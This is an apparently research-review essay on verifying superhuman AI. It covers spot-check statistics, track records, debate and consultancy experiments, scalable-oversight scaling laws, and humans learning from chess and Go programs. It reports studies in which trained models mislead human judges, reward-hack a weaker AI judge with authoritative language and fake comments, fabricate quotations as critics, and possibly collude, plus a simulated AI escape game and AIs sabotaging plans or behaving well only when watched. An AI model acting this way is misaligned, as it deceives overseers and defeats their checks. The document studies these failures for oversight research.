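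To decide how many checks are enough, she keeps a running score that starts at 1. Let *q* be an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a check. Each time a check passes, she multiplies the score by 1/*q*, so a check that false claims rarely pass counts for more. She accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the risk she will tolerate of accepting a false claim. For a 5% risk, she needs a score of 20. If she sometimes makes mistakes, she replaces *q* with 1 − *c*(1 − *q*), where *c* is a lower limit on the chance that she does a check correctly, so each pass counts for less.

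Zhang and colleagues prove two main theorems about this procedure:

- If the claim is false, the chance that she ever accepts it is at most *δ*, whatever the LLM does.
- If the claim is true and she needs *K* checks, the chance that she accepts it is at least *a*₁*c*₁ × *a*₂*c*₂ × … × *a*ₖ*c*ₖ, where each *a* is a lower limit on the chance that the LLM answers adequately in that round. All *K* checks have to fit within her time.

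The proof of the first theorem treats the score like a gambler's money. When the claim is false, the game is at best fair, so the score does not grow on average. Someone who starts a fair game with one dollar and never borrows has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching twenty dollars. The same limit applies to the score, however cleverly the LLM adapts its answers. But the second theorem shows that caution has a drawback, because every extra check gives a true claim another chance to fail.

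Suppose an AI plans a hospital's move to a new building, and the plan has to meet 10,000 requirements. If the plan breaks 5% of them, a random check passes 95% of the time. The chance that 59 random checks all pass is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. A reviewer who checks well under 1% of the list will therefore very probably discover that the plan is unsound.

But if the only broken requirement is the one that keeps the ventilators running, 59 random checks will find it about 0.6% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding it, the reviewer would need about 30,000 random draws with repeats allowed, which is three times the work of reading the whole list once. Random checks are much better at finding widespread faults than rare ones, and an AI could sabotage the move with a single fault.

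The reviewer may also reject a good plan by mistake. If she wrongly fails 2% of sound items, a flawless plan has only about a 30% chance (0.98⁵⁹) of passing all 59 checks. If she rechecks every item that fails, and her errors on the two checks are independent, she wrongly fails a sound item both times only 0.04% of the time, and a flawless plan passes about 98% of the time. But a confusingly written record might mislead her both times, and then the second check would help much less.

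She might also want to follow up on anything suspicious in the AI's answers, but this is risky if the AI can steer her attention. Zhang and colleagues recommend deciding before the round begins how likely each check is to be random, and assuming that her hunches will find nothing. If she tosses a coin before each check to choose between a random item and a hunch, she needs 119 clean checks instead of 59 for the same assurance.

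Some claims have a structure that makes even a single error easy to find. Suppose an AI multiplies two matrices, *A* and *B*, each a table of 100 by 100 numbers, and gets one of the 10,000 entries in the answer *C* wrong. A reviewer who checked one entry at random would almost certainly miss the error. In Freivalds' check, the reviewer instead picks a random column of zeros and ones, *r*, and tests whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*. This takes about 30,000 steps instead of the million or so needed to multiply the matrices again, and it catches a wrong answer at least half the time, wherever the error is. Using assumptions about how often people make mistakes, Zhang and colleagues calculate that a person who runs five such checks would accept a wrong answer at most 3.3% of the time. The limit is 6.2% for someone who redoes the whole multiplication by hand, because it is easy to make a mistake.

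A plan for moving a hospital has no algebraic structure that would make a single fault show up in half the tests. The check also depends on what the people who wrote the list of requirements thought to include. Every ward might meet its own requirements while the whole plan fails because all the wards need the same lift at noon. If nobody listed the lift, checking the plan against the list will not reveal the problem.

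The theorems apply only to claims that are definitely true or false, and the evidence on how well people would carry out the checks is limited. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations on difficult exam questions with a second LLM as the reviewer. The answers accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. The paper also cites experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their combined verdicts were unreliable.

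### Three thousand successes in a row

People who cannot inspect a system's work at all can still count how often it succeeds. If the system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is close to *e*⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small, and it equals 5% when *np* is about 3. So after *n* trials without a failure, people can put an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the limit is about 1 in 1,000.

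A system that failed more often than 1 time in 1,000 would have less than a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. This does not mean that a system with a clean record has a 95% chance of being that safe. One failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the upper limit on the estimated failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630.

A failure rate below 1 in 1,000 may be good enough for a tool that reads routine scans, with a doctor to catch its mistakes. Rare disasters are much harder to rule out this way, because showing that a system fails less than once in a million times would take about three million trials without a failure.

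The trials also have to be independent, and they often are not. A bank might let an AI approve 3,000 loans during a boom and find that every borrower pays on time. But all these loans depend on the same economy, so the bank has not tested how the AI's loans would perform in a recession.

Unique decisions are even harder to check. A government deciding whether to abandon its currency can't repeat the decision 3,000 times and count the failures. It could look at the AI's record on smaller decisions, but that would help only if the same abilities matter in both cases, and the government doesn't know whether they do. If the decision is irreversible, the government may not get another chance after a failure.

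A track record is least useful if the system behaves differently when more is at stake. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. More laboratory tests would only have produced more clean results. If an AI behaves well only in small matters, the rule of three gives a correct upper bound on its failure rate in those matters but no bound on its failure rate in important ones. Tests that the AI cannot distinguish from real, important decisions would help, but they are hard to build, especially if the AI is better than its testers at spotting the difference.

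Formal proofs and random checks don't have this problem, since they test the work itself. A proof's validity doesn't depend on what its author wanted, and the first theorem of Zhang and colleagues holds whatever strategy the LLM uses.

### Where the cheap checks run out

Easy checks are most common where people can state exactly what they want and a computer can test for it. This is true of much of mathematics, many properties of software, timetables, and chess endings with few pieces. In parts of science, people can check predictions by observation or experiment. They can compare a weather forecast with the next day's weather, and chemists can test whether a predicted material conducts electricity. Testing a drug takes longer and puts patients at risk, but doctors can stop a trial that goes badly.

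Strategy and policy mostly lack such checks. Suppose an AI designs a pension reform that no economist can follow. Officials could check that the sums add up, that the law contains no contradictions and that the population figures match the census. They might try parts of it in one region. But they want to know whether people will have enough to live on in 40 years, and whether another plan would have left them better off. They would learn the first too late, and they could never learn the second because nobody can observe the same country under both plans. Passing the easier checks could even make matters worse, if officials take a verified budget as a sign that the reform is wise.

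A military plan has the same defects, and the enemy may also change tactics in response to it. A company's strategy is a little easier to judge because it can be measured by profits, but a firm can make money for years while ruining what its profits depend on.

AI will probably surpass people first, and by the most, in work where they can still verify its results, which is also where its opacity does the least harm. Developers can use the same test to train a system and to check its work. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test".

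Unfortunately, as Yudkowsky points out, developers can test whether an AI is good at making better AI. They can measure whether the new model proves more theorems or writes faster code. If the new model is also a better strategist than any general or minister, they will have no comparable test of its advice.

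## Do an AI's explanations help weaker judges find the truth?

People who cannot test an AI's advice can ask the AI to explain it. A good explanation would point them to facts and steps they can judge for themselves, while a bad one would only make them more willing to agree, whether or not the advice was right. Because the listener feels convinced in both cases, researchers use questions with known answers and count how often people, or weaker AI models, choose the right one before and after hearing an AI's arguments.

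### Debate and consultancy

Most of these experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues alone.

In a debate, experimenters assign each of two AIs one of the two possible answers to a question. The AIs, often copies of the same model, argue for a few rounds, and each can criticize what the other has written. A judge who knows less than they do reads the exchange and picks an answer. If the debate is part of training, the AI whose answer the judge picked gets the reward.

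In consultancy, the experimenters give an AI, the consultant, an answer to defend, which is wrong half the time. The judge can usually ask questions, but nobody argues for the other answer. A judge who always accepted the consultant's answer would be right half the time, no better than guessing.

*Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a version in which the experts have read a short story that the judge has not. The experts can show the judge verified quotations from it. Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain knew about a leak. A consultant defending "no" could quote the captain telling the passengers that the ship is sound, and leave out the page where the engineer warns him. In a debate, an opponent would quote that page. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the errors human judges made in consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

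Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. In consultancy, nobody is assigned to refute the AI's claims. Researchers compare debate with consultancy because consultancy resembles *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots in which people rate a model's answers and trainers reward the model for high ratings.

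### A test with 507 people

The largest experiment with human judges discussed here is from October 2026. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) analysed decisions by 507 people who were not experts in the subjects they judged. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on ten scientific and technical topics such as nuclear fusion and the 3D printing of human organs. In a pair about supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned them, which held back an existing market, and the false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then gave up on the idea.

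About half the participants started with a mistaken general belief about their topic, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. This let the researchers see both whether debate corrected false beliefs and whether it led people to abandon true ones. Each participant picked a statement, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then picked again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Some participants questioned a single copy of Claude instead of reading a debate.

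| How people decided | Correct before | Correct after | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Alone, after a debate, on a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Alone, after questioning a single adviser | 51.25% | 48.75% | 1.0 |
| By majority vote, after a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| By a vote weighted by confidence, after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

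The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a result at least this large if there were no real effect, adjusted here because the researchers ran many tests. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05.

Debate helped judges answer correctly, while a single adviser only made people more confident. But the samples were small. The percentages for debate work out to 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 afterwards. Coin tosses would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time, so the judges may not have ended up much better than chance. They had also started below chance, unlike the people who questioned an adviser, so part of their improvement may be a rebound from unlucky first guesses.

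The result for related questions matters most for teaching. Someone who learned about supersonic aircraft from the debate on American policy should also do better on another question about them, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, because people scored about as well on related questions as on the debated ones. However, the score on related questions was not significantly better than chance, and the true difference between the two scores could plausibly be as large as 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other. So it is unclear whether the judges had learned something about the topic or had only changed their minds about one statement.

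Carro and colleagues got the best results by grouping answers that people had already given after reading a debate and weighting each vote in proportion to the voter's confidence. This works if confident people are right more often, as they were here. Across the individual judges and those in discussion groups, 61.3% answered correctly after the debate, compared with 75.0% of those who gave a confidence of at least 85. Discussion did not improve accuracy, since people in the discussion groups were right 63.0% of the time after reading the debate and 62.2% after discussing it.

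### Training an adviser to be believed

Carro and colleagues used Claude without training it to persuade their judges. An unopposed adviser may become more misleading if its developers reward it for being believed.

The best-known early evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards designed to imitate human approval. They then asked people to judge the models' work, giving them three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. People approved programs written after the training 14.3 percentage points more often than those written before it, but the later programs were barely more likely to be correct. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

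Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, but they learned to invent supporting evidence or to select only the evidence that suited their answer. In the programming task, participants mostly checked programs by running a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available. The trained model wrote faulty programs that passed the participants' tests, and its code was harder to read.

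These were small models even for 2024, and the judges were in a hurry, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often people would accept a current model's mistakes. But researchers have since observed the same pattern in a much more capable model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each solution was right without seeing the correct answers. The researchers had those answers, so they could tell when the weaker model was wrong.

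When the solver worked alone, its accuracy rose and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. The solver used authoritative language, declared problems flawed, and added comments written to look like the judge's. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

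Kenton and colleagues then had the same model also play a critic, which tried to convince the judge that the solver's solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver and critic were each rewarded according to their share of the votes. With the critic in place, the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the solver did not develop the same tricks. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the solver that worked alone and 77.3% for one trained on the correct answers.

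That improvement is modest. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters more because developers working on questions whose answers nobody knows could not see accuracy start to fall, and so would not know when to stop training. An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), also found that training debaters can make the judge more accurate, in debates about stories the judge could not read.

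The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. Limits of up to 150 words solved this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and put its claims in capital letters. Kenton and colleagues discuss another team's experiment, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to sway the judge with spurious objections. They think debaters will exploit the judge unless developers restrain them.

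An opponent can answer the solver's false claims, and in these experiments that was enough to keep the solver's mathematics from getting worse, although having an opponent does not make the arguments honest.

### What makes a critic useful

A critic does not always help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates when it does, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One AI proposed a solution and argued for it. Another copy of the same model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also decided after hearing only the proposer. Because the proposer defended an answer it had chosen itself, this comparison was a fairer test of a lone adviser than ordinary consultancy.

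The researchers scored the judges separately on right and wrong solutions and averaged the two scores. Plain accuracy can be misleading. If 70% of solutions are right, a judge that approves everything is 70% accurate even though it never catches a mistake.

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. A critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. Most of the benefit came from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions. In those three pairings, the share of wrong solutions it approved fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points. A proposer arguing alone had made judges more likely to approve its solutions, whether right or wrong.

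In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just repeating them. Neither was true of the other two pairings. One of those judges, OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 82% of a sample of its correct verdicts with only a proposer. When a critic was added, that fell to 31%, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had said instead.

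Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The same researchers later added a mathematics task in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), and concluded that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of ability. Long arguments seem unnecessary, at least when nobody is training the models. One objection from the critic produced almost all of the benefit, and rebuttals changed very few verdicts. Two independent advisers helped less than one critic on the programming problems, so the critic did more than add a second opinion in favour of a solution.

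Carro and colleagues' AI judges only partly fit this pattern. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but the drop was not statistically significant. These models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy than it had with the human judges.

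Panels of AI judges did not fix this. Expanding a panel from three judges to seven brought no clear benefit, and requiring copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus made their decisions worse. In panels of three copies, an outnumbered judge gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one (25.8% against 17.7%). Discussion did improve seven-judge panels of mixed models, from 58.3% to 64.3%. A company that used many copies of one model to supervise a stronger AI could therefore get a unanimous verdict that was only weak evidence of the truth.

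### As the gap grows

The judges in these experiments were only somewhat weaker than the models they judged, at least where both were AIs. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what happens when the gap is larger. They had language models of different abilities play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent. In one, the overseer looked for hidden faults in computer code. In another, set in a simulated company, it tried to stop an AI from escaping. The other two were Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify a secret killer, and debate, with the judge as the overseer.

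Engels and colleagues rated the players with Elo scores, the rating system from chess. An overseer *D* points behind its opponent in a given game has a 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)) chance of winning, so a deficit of 400 points gives it one chance in 11. The researchers also used ratings of general ability from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better reply. They fitted lines to the results to estimate how skill in each game changes with general ability.

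Engels and colleagues then considered a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks one that is stronger still. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each have an 80% chance of success would all work only 51% of the time. Even with the number of steps that gave the overseers the best odds, the estimated success rates for a gap of 400 points in general ability were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for hidden code and 9.4% for the escape game. The rates fell further as the gap grew.

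By this estimate, debate across a 400-point gap is barely better than tossing a coin. Its success rate is much higher than those of the other three games, but a judge who picks a side at random wins half of all debates, while random players almost never win the other games.

The results on one set of questions were more hopeful. Models with greater general ability were better judges but no better at misleading a judge, which suggests that improving the judge is worthwhile. On another set, ability made little difference in either role. All these results come from models available in early 2025, which misbehaved only because the researchers prompted them to. The estimates also assume that the fitted lines continue to hold. They are stronger evidence that oversight gets harder as the gap widens than they are of the exact odds at any particular gap.

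### Lessons that somebody can contest

Zhang and colleagues point out that a person reviewing a single model's answer is in the position of a judge in consultancy. A student whose only teacher is an AI is in the same position. The AI chooses what to explain and which evidence to show, and the student can ask questions but hears no informed objections.

The comparison is partly unfair to the teacher, because experimenters make a consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, while a good AI teacher might be right 95% of the time. A student who believed everything it taught would also be right 95% of the time, much more often than the judges in any of these experiments with human participants. The experiments suggest that this student would have trouble identifying the false 5%, and finding those errors is an overseer's job. But they don't show that the student would be better off ignoring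 the teacher. Zhang and colleagues cite a fact-checking experiment in which people had similar trouble spotting errors. A language model's explanations helped them work faster, but also led them to accept wrong answers that were convincing.

A teachable AI therefore helps oversight most when people can challenge or test its lessons. Testing is safer where it is possible. If an AI teaches engineers a new way to predict when bridges will crack, they can try it on old inspection records that the AI has never seen. A persuasive explanation will not make a bad method fit those records. Where no such test exists, a second AI, ideally from a different developer, could look for errors and omissions in the lesson, including any flaw the first AI left out because it plans to exploit it.

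But the critic has to know about the flaw and be willing to reveal it. Elasky and colleagues found that their critics erred mostly by endorsing wrong solutions rather than by raising false objections. Students would see such a failure as two experts agreeing. Engels and colleagues also warn that advanced AIs might cooperate to deceive the judge, in which case a debate would be no better than consultancy but would look more trustworthy.

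All of these tasks are far from superhuman work. A person with a search engine could probably answer most of Carro and colleagues' questions in a few minutes, and no outside expert had checked the statements. The other tasks involved programs, puzzles, school-competition mathematics, general knowledge and games. Researchers choose tasks like these because they need to know the right answer to score the judge. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from persuasive ones when there is no objective answer. They add that humans overseeing a superhuman AI may fail in ways that do not appear when one language model judges a similar one.

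Debate works best when an argument narrows to something the judge can check. In a debate about a computer program, the critic can name an input that makes it fail, and the judge can work through that one case. Two AIs debating a pension reform might narrow their dispute to birth rates, investment returns and how long people will choose to work. The official judging the debate could check some of those figures against past records. But if the rest depend on how millions of people will behave under rules no country has tried, the official can only judge which AI argued better.

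## Can people learn what a superhuman AI knows?

The judges in these debate experiments only had to choose between two answers. Learning is harder because people have to remember an idea and apply it to new problems without the machine. Most of the evidence comes from chess and Go, where programs play better than people, archives record decades of professionals' moves, and researchers can use a program to grade every move.

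### Four grandmasters study AlphaZero

Chess players picked up AlphaZero's h-pawn advances by looking for patterns in its games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) argue that people who search this way interpret the machine using ideas they already have, which limits what they can find. So the team looked for new ideas inside AlphaZero's neural network.

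AlphaZero picks a move by exploring many possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation it preferred and some it had rejected. At each step of a continuation, a layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers searched for a list of weights, *v*, that makes the weighted sum *v·z* higher at every step of the preferred continuation than at the same step of the rejected ones. If a plan works by preventing something, the sum has to be lower instead. Many lists of weights pass this test, so they chose the one whose absolute values have the smallest total, which leaves most of the weights at zero. This is a convex optimisation problem, so a computer can reliably find the best answer.

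Schut and colleagues call the resulting *v* a concept. It represents something that AlphaZero's chosen plan has more or less of than the alternatives. To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in its training, they used only positions where two versions of the program, one considerably stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.

Many of the candidates were useless because they described something players already knew or applied to only one position. The researchers therefore tested whether each concept could help a student AI, an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the finished program in positions involving the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

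A second filter checked for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and a set of positions from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct *v* more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 20 of every 1,000 original candidates.

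The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* thanks its four human students by name: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

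| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour weakens Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. As a result, in one continuation White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had stayed where it was. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before studying the solutions, and two of four afterwards.

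Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about 5% of the time. So luck is an unlikely explanation, but four people are too few to rule it out with much confidence.

A bigger weakness is that the experiment had no control group. Schut and colleagues had compared their machine students with others that studied random positions, but no grandmaster studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. The players may simply have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues concede this but think it less likely for players who constantly look for unusual ideas. The scoring may also have missed some learning, because the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played something else.

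### What the filter leaves out

Some of the 97.6% of candidates that the filter rejected were probably noise, but it would also have removed any real concept that was too hard for the student network. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people. The experiment can show that people can learn some of that knowledge, but not how much.

The student network was also an imperfect substitute for a person. The grandmasters failed to improve on five of the thirteen concepts that passed the filter, and they might have been able to learn some of the concepts it rejected.

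The four human students were selected just as carefully, all from the top 0.004% of ranked players. If only players this strong can learn an idea, it can be taught but won't spread far.

The failures suggest why some ideas are hard to teach. In one puzzle, AlphaZero advanced a pawn on the edge of the board to weaken Black's pawns. The grandmaster rejected the move because Black could hold on to an extra pawn. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* suggests that AlphaZero gives less weight than people do to the number of pieces and more to space and activity, and that the grandmaster may have needed more examples to learn this concept.

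AlphaZero also chooses moves as if its opponent were perfect, and it does not tire. Human players often simplify a good position to reduce the risk of a mistake, even if this gives away a little of their advantage. Part of the difference between their moves and AlphaZero's may therefore be sensible caution, which teaching should not remove.

### Seventy years of Go

Go provides much more data. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. One of its moves was so strange that DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee thought for more than 12 minutes before replying, and lost the game (Dean, 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*).

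Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a later program, KataGo, to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They compared the chance of winning after each move with the chance after KataGo's best move. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of superhuman programs in 2017.

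The players might only have memorised the machine's moves, so the researchers looked for improvement where memory could not help. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and these moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 almost every game had reached a sequence nobody had played before. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the moves KataGo recommended.

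Go players also became better at innovating. Before AlphaGo, the move that first made a game different from all earlier ones scored an average of 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards, it scored about 0.09 points lower. All of these results cover only the first 60 moves of each game.

TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player who trains with AI, argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that the data collected by Shin and colleagues show AI has had a minimal effect on human performance. The dispute is partly about the size of the improvement, which can be real and still leave people far behind the AI.

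*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of how much players improved. It covers 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals from 2015 to 2019, and concentrates on the first 30 moves of each game, 15 by each player. In February 2017, an update to a program called Leela gave the public its first superhuman Go program. Before then, each of these opening moves lowered a professional's chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. Afterwards, the average loss was 0.756 points smaller, or about 1.71. At its largest, the improvement closed 47.6% of the gap, so more than half of it remained almost three years after players got access to the program.

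Suppose that a professional starts with even chances against an opponent who makes no such errors, and that the losses simply add up. After 15 moves, with most of the game still to play, the professional's chance of winning would be about 13% at the old rate and about 24% at the new rate.

Professionals are not allowed to use programs during matches, so the improvement reflects what they learned beforehand. They also chose the program's top-rated move more often. Choi and colleagues found no such improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, which played far below professional level.

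Both studies have a weakness, because a program grades the players. If players merely switched to openings the program rates highly, their grades would rise whether or not they had become harder to beat. The programs are so much stronger than people that their ratings of openings are probably sound, and the match results support this. Younger players, whose grades improved most, won 53.1% of their games against older players in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% in the next three years.

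### Who learned the most

Players under 27 improved more than older players, by 0.20 to 0.27 percentage points per move. Choi and colleagues suggest this is because younger people trust algorithms more and are more used to new technology. The researchers didn't know which players used the programs, and some older players certainly did, so they think the true effect of using one is larger than this difference.

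Players in China and South Korea improved more than players in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was much lower. An expert told the researchers that the Japanese regard Go as an art form, which may have made them slower to learn from a machine. The programs were equally available in all three countries, so access alone does not explain who learns from them.

Skill made less difference than age. The weakest fifth of the professionals closed up to 49.3% of their gap to the program, and the top tenth closed up to 44.8%. Learning from AI therefore slightly reduced the difference between strong and weak professionals, while it increased the difference between young and old.

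The stage of the game mattered more. The younger players' additional improvement was 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves but only 0.050 over the first 180. By that measure, about two-thirds of their extra gain over 180 moves came in the first 30. Openings recur, so players can study them at home. By the middle of the game every position is new, and players have to apply general ideas under time pressure. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), which covers whole games by South Korean professionals, reports an average loss of 3.5% per move. That is well above the later study's figure for openings, though the two studies used different data.

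### Playing more like a machine

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) extends the record to 2026 and measures style instead of quality. The researchers divide each position into groups of stones and contested areas, and estimate how strongly the fate of each depends on the others. They call this interdependence "tension". When tension is high, a single move can change the situation all over the board.

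Tension in professional games stayed fairly steady from 1980 to 2007. It began to rise around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its pre-2008 level. Professionals now leave more fights unresolved, as the strongest programs do.

The rise started eight years before AlphaGo's victory, so superhuman AI can't have caused all of it. Cerioli and colleagues note that it coincided with better Go software, including early versions of Crazy Stone. But the version that Choi and colleagues tested didn't measurably improve professionals' openings, so early software is a doubtful explanation. Human players may already have been changing their style for their own reasons, and AlphaGo may have sped up the change.

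Playing in a machine-like style also doesn't make someone as strong as a machine. Beginners create the most tension, by getting into messy fights. In balanced positions, professionals make more errors as the middle of the game gets more complicated, while programs' error rates stay low. Players seem to have learned to enter complex positions but not to handle them as well as a program does.

Even so, the best players have improved a great deal. In September 2026, ten years after his defeat, Lee Sedol compared the gap in skill between himself and Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, to the gap between heaven and earth, according to *알파고 이후 AI 고도화* (2026) in Financial News, a South Korean newspaper. Lee no longer plays professionally, and Shin has trained with AI since 2017. That July, Shin lost the first game of a match against KataGo and won the next two, according to *AI 넘은 申의 한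 수* (2026) in Segye Ilbo, another South Korean newspaper. Three games are too few to show that people have caught up, and the result of such a match depends on any handicap and on how much computing power the program may use.

### When explanations fail

Go programs show players good moves and the chance of winning after each, but don't give reasons. If AI systems could put their ideas into words, people might learn much faster. Some recent work suggests this will be difficult.

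Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined an 18-layer neural network that plays at grandmaster level without looking ahead. They tested whether a simple classifier could detect familiar features of a position, such as a knight on a secure advanced square, from the network's activity at several layers. Early in the network, their best method was right about 80% to 85% of the time. By the fifteenth layer, accuracy was typically between 50% and 65%, not far above guessing.

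Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's later layers drift towards "alien" representations. If so, people would have trouble learning how the network chooses its moves. But a network might also discard a feature after using it. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* offers a similar explanation for a dip in the part of AlphaZero's network that reduces the whole position to a single number.

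Other evidence from AlphaZero is more encouraging. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found many human concepts in its network, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues taught grandmasters ideas taken from the network's later layers. AlphaZero is superhuman, while the network that Lomasov and colleagues studied is not. So the drift is a reason to expect difficulty, but it doesn't show that an AI's knowledge becomes unteachable as the AI gets stronger.

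A language model could also explain what a chess program is doing. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, asked eight models why Stockfish, the strongest chess program, preferred one move to another. The models saw positions from after each move. They had to name features present after the good move and absent after the worse one, and write each feature as a short computer program. Press and Golubev then tested these features on 24 new positions. In eight of them, the player had made the good move but later lost the advantage, so a useful feature should have been absent there too.

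A feature's score was its lowest accuracy on the three kinds of position. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1%, and the best of the eight models averaged only 17.3%. The models' explanations often described incidental details. For one position, Fable 5 pointed out that White's queen was on its starting square and Black's was at the edge of the board. Both facts were still true after White had lost the advantage.

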